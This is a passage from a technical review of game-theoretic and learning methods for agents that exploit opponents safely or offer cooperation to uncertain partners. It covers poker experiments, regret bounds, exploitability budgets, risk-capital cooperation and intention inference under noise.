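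A test of this approach used a tiny poker game with six cards, played for 1,000 hands and repeated 40,000 times. Against an opponent that acted at random, a nearly exact equilibrium strategy won £0.141 per hand. An agent that started from the same strategy but risked its accumulated gifts as it went along won £0.270. An agent that waited until its gifts could cover the risk of a full best response won £0.202, and one that saved its gifts for the final hands won £0.172.

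A worse starting strategy led to higher winnings. This strategy came from solving the game with three cards and stretching the answer to cover six. It won only £0.036 per hand by itself, but £0.481 when the agent also risked its gifts. This is probably because its worst case was a loss of £0.098 per hand instead of £0.061, so ordinary results counted as larger gifts and the agent could take more risk. The higher winnings therefore partly reflect a weaker guarantee against losses.

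### A guarantee of gains as well as safety

Risking only past winnings protects the agent from losses but does not guarantee that it will exploit a weak opponent. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider et al., 2025) proves that an agent can have both guarantees in some games. The paper measures gains by *regret*, which is how much more a given fixed strategy would have earned against the same opponent moves. Common learning algorithms keep the regret against every fixed strategy to around $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. They eventually exploit a weak opponent but may lose around $\sqrt T$ to a strong one. Minimax play loses nothing in a symmetric zero-sum game but may never win anything.

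Their algorithm plays a mixture of the minimax strategy and a learner. It initially gives the learner a small weight of $1/R$, where $R$ is a bound on the learner's regret. When the algorithm estimates that some fixed strategy would have beaten minimax play by more than $2R$, it doubles the learner's weight and restarts the learner.

Consider its results relative to minimax play. Phase $k$ can lose at most $2^{k-1}$, but the algorithm leaves a phase only after gaining at least that amount. By the start of phase $k$ it has therefore gained at least

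$$1+2+\dots+2^{k-2}=2^{k-1}-1,$$

so its total loss never exceeds 1, where 1 is the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs in a round. (These amounts are estimates during play, but the bound of 1 holds for the true expected loss.) Meanwhile, its regret against the best fixed strategy stays at roughly $\sqrt T/\delta$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability that the minimax strategy gives to any action.

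The guarantee depends on $\delta$ because the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took. Minimax play in rock-paper-scissors uses every action a third of the time, so the agent learns about all of them without taking any extra risk. Lattimore proved in 2015 that the two guarantees are incompatible if the safe strategy is always the same action. The sharing game is an example, since an agent that plays safe always stakes 0 and therefore learns nothing. Müller and colleagues suggest using only the actions that belong to the minimax strategy, but in the sharing game the only such action is to stake 0.

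The algorithm can also be slow to increase the learner's weight. For 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the settings in the proof give the learner an initial weight of 0.7%. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the algorithm takes about 560 rounds to double that weight to 1.4%.

The algorithm did better than this suggests in the researchers' tests, which used 1,000 rounds of a three-card poker game. Against an opponent that always bluffed with the lowest card, it at first won about as much as minimax play, which gained nothing, and then began to exploit the opponent almost as well as possible. A standard learner lost money at the start before reaching the same rate of winning.

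### Switching between a greedy and a conservative policy

*Greedy When Sure and Conservative When Uncertain About the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to games that require neural networks. Its system, GSCU, first learns to summarise an opponent's policy as an embedding, a short list of numbers that is similar for similar policies. It then trains a single policy that takes an embedding as input and responds as well as it can to that opponent. During play, GSCU computes a posterior over embeddings and never has to decide which type of opponent it is facing.

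The agent can use an adversarial bandit algorithm to choose between a greedy policy, which responds to the current posterior, and a fixed conservative policy. The algorithm receives only the payoff of the policy it picked, and doesn't assume that a policy that did well will continue to do so. It shifts probability towards the more successful policy but keeps trying the other. To avoid undervaluing a policy it rarely picks, it can divide each payoff by the probability of having picked that policy, so a payoff of 1 from a policy with a 25% chance of being picked counts as 4. Fu and colleagues show that switching in this way has a better regret guarantee than always using either policy.

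This protects the agent from a posterior that is confidently wrong, because it judges the greedy policy by its results. But the agent discovers that the greedy policy is failing only by losing, and nothing limits how much it loses before then. A deceptive opponent can let the greedy policy win until the agent relies on it. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, therefore group GSCU with methods that cope well with modelling errors, not with those that guarantee safety. They propose an intermediate standard, *adaptation safety*, which requires only that adapting to an opponent not make the agent's strategy more exploitable, since the strategies agents play in large games are exploitable anyway.

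### Checking the finished strategy

All these methods limit losses through the way the agent arrives at its strategy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) instead has the agent measure how exploitable a finished strategy is before using it. The method is for two-player zero-sum games small enough for a computer to search completely. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and a loss budget. At set points during play, it reconsiders its strategy in four steps.

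**Confidence intervals.** The agent records how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations, such as when it holds a strong hand and faces a raise. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, this produces 30 frequencies. The agent calculates a confidence interval for each one that remains valid however often it is checked, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary test would cause more false alarms. The agent flags a frequency only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from equilibrium play. The chance that it wrongly flags any of the 30 during a match is at most 5%.

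To be cautious, the agent models its opponent as deviating from equilibrium play by the smallest amount that its interval allows. Suppose an equilibrium player would fold 20% of the time in some situation, and the agent's interval for this opponent runs from 35% to 55%. The agent then assumes that the opponent folds 35% of the time, 15 points more than the equilibrium player. In situations without a flagged frequency, it assumes equilibrium play.

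To compute a restricted response, the agent assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability $p$ at each decision and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. The value of $p$ can range from 0 to 0.9.

**A check against the budget.** The agent calculates the most that any opponent could win against the complete candidate strategy, beyond the value of the game:

$$B(\sigma)=\max_\tau u_{\text{opp}}(\sigma,\tau)-v_{\text{opp}}.$$

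The agent plays the candidate only if $B$ is within the budget. Otherwise it discards the candidate and keeps or returns to a lower value of $p$. If the candidate passes, the agent may try a higher $p$, moving up at most two levels at a time.

The opponent model does not appear in the formula for $B$. If the model is wrong, the agent may choose an unprofitable strategy, but its expected loss per hand relative to the value of the game can't exceed the budget. This holds even if the opponent knows the strategy and adapts to it.

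Li and Huang tested the method against 24 programmed opponents in Leduc hold'em, for 800 hands each and with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Half of the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and half deviated slightly from equilibrium play in every situation. The researchers compared several rules:

| Rule | Average gain | Worst exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | about 0 |
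| All-or-nothing | 0.034 | not measured |
| Simple mixture | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, fixed $p=0.5$ | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Certified method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Chips per hand; gains are for the last fifth of the hands.

The certified method gained 6.2 times as much as the all-or-nothing rule, which tests a suspected weakness in a tenth of hands and switches to a full best response once the tests have won money. Against three opponents, the tests lost money and never produced enough evidence for the rule to switch. The simple mixture uses the same model as the certified method and plays a full best response to that model half the time. It gained slightly more than the certified method, but its worst exploitability was 13.6 times the budget.

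Mixing a best response with equilibrium play was the best possible approach in matching pennies, but it failed here because a best response to a nearly perfect opponent uses extreme actions to exploit tiny edges. Those actions make the agent highly exploitable, and mixing in equilibrium play only partly reduces that exploitability. A restricted response avoids many of the extreme actions. Against one opponent that called too often, a restricted response with a perfect model captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability.

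The restricted response also seems to explain most of the method's success. With $p$ fixed at 0.5, it earned nearly as much and happened to stay within the budget. The check is useful mainly because it keeps the method within the budget without relying on a lucky choice of $p$. In another set of tests, fixing $p$ at 0.7 exceeded the same budget by 65%.

The researchers also tested the method against adaptive opponents in Leduc, a larger version of Leduc, and Liar's Dice. In 36,000 hands, the expected loss never exceeded the calculated limit by more than the solver's small margin of error. Since the limit follows from a proof, this mainly confirms that the software works correctly. The comparison with an agent that had no budget is more informative. Against a Leduc opponent that pretended to be weak and then played a best response, the certified agent lost 0.009 chips per hand, while the agent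 without a budget lost 1.25.

The budget, like Guo's limit on testing, applies to each hand separately, so the agent could still lose 120 chips over 800 hands. To limit its total loss, the agent would need to combine the check with something like the account of past winnings.

The method's greatest weakness is its slow start. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the agent needs about 1,000 observations to confirm the difference, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations per kind of situation. The agent began to exploit one of the 12 slightly deviating opponents within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In the larger version of Leduc, it confirmed a deviation in none of 12 opponents within 800 hands, one within 2,400 and four within 5,000. Even against three opponents there whose errors were worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a perfect exploiter,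 the agent gained nothing in 800 hands because the situations where they made those errors came up too rarely.

Ten rounds with a stranger are too few to meet this standard of evidence. To rule out, at the 5% level, that a partner honours at most 5/6 of stakes, a sharing-game agent would need to see at least 17 honoured stakes in a row. With the strong assumptions behind the list of two types, it needs to see only two. An agent that drops those assumptions is safer, but it may play safe for the whole interaction.

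### When interests partly overlap

Most of these guarantees are for zero-sum games, where an opponent that helps itself necessarily hurts the agent. In other games, a selfish partner and a hostile one may behave very differently. Damer and Gini therefore give the agent two settings. The weight $w$ is its trust in the prediction, and $r$ is the loss it will tolerate relative to the safety value. The agent chooses the strategy $\sigma$ that maximises

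$$w\,u(\sigma,m)+(1-w)\,u(\sigma,b(\sigma))\quad\text{subject to}\quad u(\sigma,a)\ge v-r\ \text{ for every action }a.$$

Here $m$ is the predicted strategy, and $b(\sigma)$ is what a partner would do if it knew $\sigma$ and cared only about its own payoff. The main expression prepares the agent for a selfish partner, and the constraint protects it from a hostile one.

They illustrate the method with a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors that adds Spock and lizard. Each move beats two of the others, and both players gain or lose an extra half-point depending on the pair of moves, so they have some interests in common. Suppose the agent predicts rock and $r$ is 1.5, which is large enough to allow any strategy. If $w$ is above 0.6, the agent always plays Spock, which wins 1.5 if the prediction is right and loses 0.5 to a selfish opponent. Below 0.6, it plays Spock 60% of the time and scissors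 40%. This earns 0.7 whether the prediction is right or the opponent is selfish, because a selfish opponent then has no better move than rock.

(At exactly these percentages, paper is equally good for the opponent and would cost the agent 0.1. Playing scissors slightly more often makes rock the opponent's only best choice.)

A hostile opponent could still do more damage. If the agent plays pure Spock, the opponent would play lizard and the agent would lose 1.5. If the agent plays the mixture, the opponent would play Spock and the agent would lose 0.6. An agent that tolerates a loss of at most 0.6 can therefore play the mixture but not pure Spock, however much it trusts its prediction.

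The agent learns $w$ during play by comparing two hypotheses, that the partner follows the prediction and that the partner responds selfishly. It starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule after each of the partner's moves. It assumes that a selfish partner chooses move $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u_2(\sigma,a)}$, where $u_2$ is the partner's payoff, so that one imperfect move does not lead it to reject the selfish hypothesis. It estimates $\lambda$, the partner's sensitivity to payoffs, from the moves so far. For $r$, it uses the allowance from safe policy selection.

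Damer and Gini tested this over 100 rounds with a deliberately crude prediction method. In the five-move game, the agent took 10 to 20 rounds to recognise a selfish opponent that knew its strategy, and then used that knowledge to earn more than the safety value. Safe policy selection alone earned only the safety value, because it treated the selfish opponent as hostile. Against a truly hostile opponent, both methods soon retreated to safe play. They did worse against an opponent that watched for 50 rounds and then began to exploit what it had seen. After 50 good rounds, the agent had a large allowance and was nearly certain that its opponent was not selfish, so neither setting protected it until its predictions matched the opponent's new behaviour.

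Several of the other safeguards also fail outside zero-sum games. Li and Huang's check limits what the opponent can win, which in a zero-sum game is also what the agent can lose. If a partner in the sharing game gained 1 by breaking a promise and the agent lost 5 as a result, the same budget would permit five times the intended loss. The agent can fix this by calculating its own worst payoff directly.

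A limit relative to the safety value can also become meaningless. Suppose the sharing-game partner had another action that gave the agent −20 whatever it staked. The safety value for the round would then be −20. Staking everything could not bring a worse result, so even an agent that tolerated no loss below the safety value could do it. Damer and Gini don't use safe policy selection in games with such a punishing move.

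In other games, the safe strategy rules out cooperation. In one version of the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gains an extra 1 and the other loses 1. Only naming 1 guarantees a payoff of 1, so an agent that insists on its safety value must name 1. If it accepts a guaranteed payoff of 0 instead, it can name 10. A selfish partner that knows this earns 10 by naming either 9 or 10, which leaves the agent with 8 or 10. Against a selfish partner that knew the agent's strategy, the restricted Nash response quickly led to both players naming 1, while the methods that planned for a selfish reply did well.

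Low regret is a poor goal when the partner reacts to the agent's moves, because regret is calculated as if the partner's moves would have stayed the same. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 4. An agent that cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner for 100 rounds earns 300. Constant defection would have earned 400 against the same 100 cooperative moves, so the agent's regret is 100. But if the agent had defected every time, the partner would have retaliated from the second round on, and the agent would have earned only 202.

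## Offering cooperation to a partner who may exploit it

The tit-for-tat partner at the end of the last section would have repaid cooperation for a hundred rounds. An agent that insists on its safety value never learns this, because in many games the only safe action is to withhold cooperation. In the sharing game, such an agent misses out on a gain but does no other harm. When the partner is also deciding whom to trust, the agent's caution can make a willing partner stop wanting to cooperate.

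### When both sides are cautious

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are the standard examples. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone, so "cooperate" means hunting stag and "defect" means hunting hare. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, scaled both games to payoffs between 0 and 1:

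| Agent, partner | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 1 | 0, 0.75 |
| Defect, cooperate | 1, 0 | 0.75, 0 |
| Defect, defect | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

In both games, defecting guarantees 0.25 and cooperating guarantees nothing, so the safety value is 0.25. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields 0.25 more in each round whatever the partner does, so a selfish agent has a reason to cooperate only if cooperating affects later rounds. In the stag hunt, cooperating has the higher expected payoff in the current round if the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate.

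Suppose two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each defects in the first round and then copies the other's last move. Either would answer cooperation with cooperation, but they defect against each other forever. Bayesian updating can't help them, because a partner that always defects would have produced the same record as one that would cooperate if the other did so first.

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, shows that expectations can decide the outcome even in a single round between players who care about each other. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If each player counts the other's payoff at half weight, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 4 + 2 = 6, and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, defecting is worth 2 + 1 = 3, and cooperating is worth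 2.5. Each player therefore wants to do whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection each confirm the expectations that led to them. This holds for any weight between 1/4 and 2/3, so players can know the true distribution of weights and still end up in either outcome. Such a range exists only when defecting raises a player's own payoff more against a defector (here by 2) than against a cooperator (here by 1).

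Hashidate also finds that doubt about one's own belief can prevent cooperation. In this example, a player should cooperate if the chance that the other player will cooperate is above one-third. A player who correctly estimates this chance at 45%, but lowers the estimate to 30% in case it is wrong, defects.

A general dislike of risk has a similar effect, as Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, prove for the stag hunt. Suppose catching a stag pays 4, a hare always pays 2, and hunting stag alone pays 0. An agent that maximises its average payoff hunts stag if the chance $q$ that its partner will do so exceeds 50%. If the agent instead subtracts half the standard deviation from each action's average payoff, it hunts stag only when

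$$4q-0.5\times4\sqrt{q(1-q)}>2,$$

which requires $q$ above 72%. In the simulated stag hunts of *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), which used the same payoffs, strongly risk-averse pairs settled on hare and earned about 20 between them, while less risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned about 60. But the stag hunters' results fell sharply when the researchers disturbed a partner's behaviour, and the hare hunters' barely changed.

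### Investing a small loss in cooperation

Roman and colleagues looked for a way to cooperate without giving up much safety. They start from two beliefs about how the partner would respond to each strategy the agent might choose. Under the worst-case belief $p^A$, the partner does whatever hurts the agent most. Under the cooperative belief $p^C$, the partner will cooperate at least as much in future if the agent now cooperates with at least some probability $x$, and otherwise no more than before. The agent best-responds to a mixture,

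$$p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p^A+\varepsilon\,p^C,$$

much as the restricted Nash response mixes a prediction with a worst case. They call the amount the agent is willing to lose its *risk capital*, and call a strategy *$\varepsilon$-safe* if its expected payoff against any opponent is at least $v-\varepsilon$, where $v$ is the safety value.

Their main safety proposition is that every best response to this mixture is $\varepsilon$-safe, provided that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This holds because a strategy's expected payoff under the mixture is at most $\varepsilon$ above its worst-case expected payoff. A best response does at least as well under the mixture as the safe strategy, whose expected payoff is at least $v$ under any belief. Its expected payoff is therefore at least $v-\varepsilon$ whatever the opponent does.

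If the agent plans over many rounds, the limit grows with the range of its total payoff. When each round counts 10% less than the one before, the totals in a long prisoner's dilemma can differ by about 10, so a weight of 3.7% on the cooperative belief permits a loss of 0.37. That weight is also just enough to make full cooperation a best response, because cooperating loses the agent 0.25 now but, under the cooperative belief, gains it 0.75 in every later round, worth 6.75 in total after discounting.

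Another of their propositions is that there is an $\varepsilon$-safe strategy within $\varepsilon$ of any Nash equilibrium strategy. This is true if the equilibrium strategy is itself safe, as hunting hare is, but it fails for the equilibrium in which both players hunt stag. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, an agent within $\varepsilon$ of that equilibrium hunts stag at least 95% of the time, so it earns at most 0.0125 against a hare hunter, and a safe strategy must earn at least 0.20.

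Accepting a small loss can be worthwhile because cooperation can gain the agent many times as much. Suppose the agent in the prisoner's dilemma starts with a capital of 0.01, the total it is willing to lose. In each round it cooperates with the probability that puts its current capital at risk, then adds its expected payoff above 0.25 to that capital, as in the method of risking past winnings. The partner defects in the first round and afterwards cooperates with the probability the agent used in the previous round.

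| Round | Capital before | Agent cooperates | Partner cooperates | Capital after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 4% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 12% | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 12% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 36% | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 36% | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 100% | 0% | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 8% | 100% | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 100% | 8% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 100% | 100% | 1.06 |

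The capital triples every two rounds, and from round 9 the agent always cooperates. Against a partner that always defects, it loses 0.01 in the first round and nothing after that. If the agent started with a hundredth as much capital, it would begin cooperating steadily in round 17 instead. Roman and colleagues prove that, in general, the delay before steady cooperation grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$ and, past a certain point, doesn't depend on how long the interaction lasts.

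However, this growth depends on a partner that can see the agent's *probability* of cooperating. If the partner sees only the action, there is a 96% chance that it sees a defection in round 1 and defects in reply. By then the agent has used up its capital, so it never cooperates again. This problem goes away if the agent can cooperate partially, by visibly contributing 4% of a resource.

Their algorithm, ARCTIC (the initials of the paper's title), starts with $\varepsilon=0$. In each round, it best-responds to the mixed belief and then updates $\varepsilon$ the same way as the capital in the table, up to a maximum of 1.

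Two such agents begin in the same position as the two cautious copiers. Neither earns more than its safety value, so neither has a surplus to risk on offering cooperation. Only an occasional random action can start them cooperating.

The researchers trained neural networks to play this way and compared them with an ordinary learner and with an agent that held only the cooperative belief. Over 100 rounds, each player scores 25 in either game if both always defect. If both always cooperate, each scores 75 in the prisoner's dilemma and 100 in the stag hunt.

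| Agent | Dilemma, with a copy | Dilemma, with a defector | Stag hunt, with a copy | Stag hunt, with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.0 | 25.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Cooperative belief only | 55.2 | 9.9 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| ARCTIC, no starting capital | 34.1 | 24.8 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC, starting capital of 1 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 73.4 | 24.6 |

Starting capital nearly tripled what two ARCTIC agents earned together in the stag hunt and reduced an ARCTIC agent's earnings against a defector by only about 0.2. Because of their caution, the two agents still earned less in the stag hunt than two ordinary learners, which earned almost the maximum. Caution also reduced the earnings of willing partners. An ordinary learner earned 78.6 in the stag hunt with an ARCTIC agent that had no starting capital, compared with 99.5 with a copy of itself.

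The method needs a known safety value and a clear definition of cooperation, which complex tasks may not provide. It also does nothing to secure a fair share of the gains. If the agent always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and its partner does so 40% of the time, the agent earns 0.30 per round and the partner 0.90. The agent's capital keeps growing, because 0.30 is more than 0.25. (A partner can extort an adaptive learner in this way on purpose, as the next section describes.)

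### Estimating how willing the partner is

Some interactions have no action that is obviously the cooperative one. Damer and Gini, in *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, earlier studied pairs that play a new, randomly generated game every time, with 16 actions each. An agent can't copy its partner's last move when the moves keep changing, so it estimates the partner's *attitude* instead. This is a number $A$ between −1 and 1, and a player with attitude $A$ acts as though its payoff were

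$$u_{\text{own}}+A\,u_{\text{other}}.$$

At 1 the player maximises the total for both sides, at 0 it is indifferent to the other, and at −1 it is spiteful.

The partner's choice also depends on what attitude it expects from the agent and on which equilibrium it plays when there are several. The agent therefore keeps 400 guesses, each a combination of these three unknowns, and reweights them by Bayes' rule after every game. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, the agent draws a new set from them with some random variation, so that it can still track a partner whose behaviour changes.

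The agent then sets its own attitude 0.1 above its estimate of the partner's, kept between 0 and 1. It doesn't return a partner's spite, because that would lower its own payoff. If two agents both start at 0 and estimate each other correctly, they reach full cooperation in ten steps. With a selfish partner, the agent stays at 0.1, where it gives up one unit only if the partner gains at least ten. The agent therefore loses little by offering cooperation, although this isn't a guarantee like $\varepsilon$-safety.

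The method worked well with partners whose attitudes drifted gradually, and the agent's payoffs remained high even when the drift was fast. But if the partner had more than a 5% chance of suddenly switching to an entirely new attitude before each game, the agent couldn't learn anything useful in time.

### When an accident looks like a betrayal

A defection may also be a mistake, such as a lost message or a failed action. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every intended action had a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of turning into its opposite. (Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise level, not risk capital.) Their agent keeps a belief about what its partner *meant* to do. If it thought beforehand that the partner would intend to cooperate with probability $p$, and it then sees a defection, the probability that the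 partner meant to cooperate is

$$\frac{\varepsilon p}{\varepsilon p+(1-\varepsilon)(1-p)}.$$

The defection is more likely than not to have been an accident only if $p>1-\varepsilon$. With 10% noise, an agent that was 95% sure its partner was cooperative puts the chance of an accident at 68%, while one that was 85% sure puts it at 39%.

Mahadew and Shock ran each pairing 30 times for 5,000 rounds. Without noise, two agents that inferred intentions cooperated almost all the time. Both cooperated in about 80% of rounds with 5% noise, 60% with 10% noise and 25% with 15% noise. Noise alone explains some of this decline, because two players who always meant to cooperate would both succeed in only 90%, 81% and 72% of rounds, but the drop to 25% is much larger. Cooperation declined more gradually among agents that treated every action as intended, and with 15% noise they earned more than the agents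 that inferred intentions.

The agents whose cooperation collapsed could still tell accidents from hostility. According to the researchers' calculations, five rounds would be enough to distinguish a consistently cooperative partner from a consistently hostile one about 97% of the time, even with 15% noise. But an unlucky run of accidents eventually led one agent to retaliate. The other agent correctly recognised this as deliberate and retaliated in turn. Each then learned that its partner often meant to defect, which was now true. Cooperation did not collapse in this way with a tit-for-tat partner, which has no beliefs for accidents to distort.

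The agents' first beliefs made a large difference. In a further set of runs, the researchers gave both agents different priors about how a partner responds:

| Noise | Highest possible | Uniform prior | Prior favouring reciprocity | Prior favouring defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 79% | 87% | 89% |
| 10% | 81% | 62% | 80% | 71% |
| 15% | 72% | 26% | 71% | 14% |

Share of rounds in which both agents cooperated.

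Agents that expected reciprocity from the start came close to the highest possible rate at every noise level. With 15% noise, whether cooperation survived depended on the choice of prior.

It also helped to react slowly. In shorter tuning runs with 5% noise, pairs that revised their model of each other every 50 rounds both cooperated in 82% of rounds, while pairs that revised it every 5 rounds did so in 16%. Ganguly and colleagues recommend something similar for agents that learn during play, since a partner can mistake one agent's experiments for defections. They multiply each learning step by

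$$\frac{1}{1+\beta\,\hat p(1-\hat p)},$$

where $\hat p$ is the partner's recent rate of cooperation and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The steps are smallest when the partner is least predictable. Agents that learned this way kept cooperating nearly all the time under noise that ended cooperation between ordinary learners, though they failed when the partner's behaviour changed too drastically. So caution about changing one's mind can protect cooperation, even though caution about payoffs discourages it.

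Deliberate tests can help a pair recover from a breakdown in cooperation. Mahadew and Shock's agents choose actions partly for the information they bring. An agent has seen little of how its partner responds to cooperation after a breakdown, so cooperating is the more informative action just when its expected payoff looks poor. If the partner reciprocates, the agent's trust begins to return. Without this value of information, neither kind of agent reached a mutual cooperation rate of 20% with a tit-for-tat partner in noisy play. With it, the agents that inferred intentions reached 70% at 10% noise. These results show that the agents needed tests to learn that a partner reciprocates, but they don't separately measure how often tests repaired a breakdown. Tests weren't enough for pairs with a uniform prior to recover at 15% noise.

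The agents that inferred intentions also had the advantage of knowing the exact noise level, which the others didn't know. Inferring intentions made little difference in the stag hunt, because nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator and so the cause of a defection matters less.

### Predicting a partner and caring about it

An agent could read its partner perfectly and still use what it learns only for itself. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tried to separate the two abilities. Their agents value an outcome at

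$$(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{own}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{other}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed level of concern for the partner. Some of the agents also infer from the partner's moves how cooperative, reciprocal, predictable and concerned it is. They played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects.

Pairs with no concern for each other almost never both cooperated, whether or not they could infer anything about their partners. Pairs with $\lambda=0.6$ both cooperated in 95% of rounds. Learning that a partner was cooperative raised mutual cooperation by at most 5.8 percentage points (from 46.9% to 52.8%, for an agent with $\lambda=0.4$).

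Most of these agents looked only one round ahead, which largely explains the result. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so a better prediction doesn't change what a selfish agent does. Planning ahead made prediction much more useful. When an agent with $\lambda=0.3$ looked two rounds ahead instead of one, its cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner rose from 47% to 95%, and its own average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. Prediction and foresight can therefore produce much of the cooperation that concern for the partner would, but only if the partner responds to what the agent does.

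A fixed level of concern also leaves the agent open to exploitation. Agents with $\lambda=0.6$ kept cooperating with selfish partners and earned about 5 less per round than those partners did. The formula also sets a lower threshold for cooperating with defectors than with cooperators. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, which is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, so the threshold is only 0.2. An agent with $\lambda=0.3$ therefore has more reason to cooperate after learning that its partner is a defector. Damer and Gini's rule avoids this by making the agent's concern depend on the partner's.

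### Partners who want something else

A partner may also decline to cooperate because it has a different goal. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, point out that sharing a journey with a friend makes sense only if both are going the same way. They describe two opposite errors: pursuing a joint goal that the partner doesn't share, and working alone when a shared goal is available.

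In one task, two agents move around a grid. Each corner gives an agent a reward of either 1 or 0, depending on that agent's goals, but only if both agents go there. The centre gives 0.2 to an agent that goes there alone. Heading for a corner worth 1 is therefore the better choice if the partner is more than 20% likely to come too. This threshold is far below the sharing game's 83%, because if the partner has different goals, the agent misses out on only the 0.2 it could have earned alone.

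The GRILL method first learns from recordings how agents pursue each goal, then learns by trial and error which goal to choose. In a second task, where agents gather fruit and some fruits need two gatherers, it chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, whether the partners' goals overlapped fully, partly or not at all. It mainly avoided futile attempts at cooperation. But when the partners shared goals, it worked alone too often, slightly more often than the comparison methods.

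The agents could see a noisy signal of each other's goals. When the signal was fairly clear, adding a network that predicted the partner's actions raised GRILL's score in the fruit task by 5.5%. With a very noisy signal it raised the score by 95%, and with no signal by 143%. So inferring goals from behaviour helps most when an agent has no easier way to find out what its partner wants.

### Whether to start generously

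Whether an agent should cooperate first depends on how long the interaction will last and how much it could lose to a bad partner. Suppose the partner in Roman and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma either always defects or defects once and then copies the agent. A generous agent cooperates for two rounds and continues only if the partner cooperates in the second, while a guarded agent always defects. The generous agent loses 0.25 in each of the two rounds if the partner is a defector, but if the partner is a copier, it loses 0.25 once and then gains 0.5 per round. The table gives the lowest probability of a copier at which the generous agent does better on average than the guarded one, for losses of 0.25 and 2.5 per round.

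| Loss when only the partner defects | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| 2.5 | never | 71% | 10% |

With a small loss and ten rounds to play, the agent should start by cooperating even if it thinks most strangers are defectors. With the larger loss, it should cooperate first only if it is fairly sure its partner is not a defector, and in a three-round interaction it should never cooperate first.

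The case for generosity is stronger if a guarded start makes the partner less likely to cooperate. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026) simulates this in an investment game. The agent invests up to 5 units, gains half the amount if the partner cooperates and loses all of it otherwise, so investing is profitable on average if the chance of cooperation exceeds two-thirds. One type of partner, the reciprocator, cooperates 90% of the time when it trusts the agent, 70% when neutral and 30% when hostile. A neutral partner turns hostile with probability 60% if the agent invests nothing, but only 10% if the agent invests the full amount.

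A neutral reciprocator is worth investing in at the start. Its average chance of cooperating is 72% after one round of full investment, but falls to 47% after one round without investment, which makes the agent's caution look justified. Once a reciprocator is hostile, it takes 2.5 rounds of full investment on average to become less hostile, and the agent loses about 6.9 units in the meantime. These figures are assumptions of the simulation, not measurements of real partners, so an agent should give them weight only where it has reason to think that its partner takes offence at caution.

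A guarded start is better when the partner's behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's. In Shah and Pashea's game, a neutral exploiter cooperates only 35% of the time, and an agent that invests fully in one loses 2.4 units on average. Generosity makes the exploiter somewhat more cooperative, but even a fully trusting one cooperates only 70% of the time, barely above the two-thirds the agent needs.

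If the agent can vary how much it contributes, it often does not have to choose between full cooperation and none. A small visible contribution gives a cautious partner something to reciprocate, and the agent loses little if the partner keeps it. The agent should make such an offer early, and repeat it after an isolated defection if accidents are common. The contribution has to be large enough for the partner to notice it and find it worth returning. An opportunist would return it too, so the agent should still limit each increase to what it can tolerate losing.

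## How neural networks and language-model agents infer types

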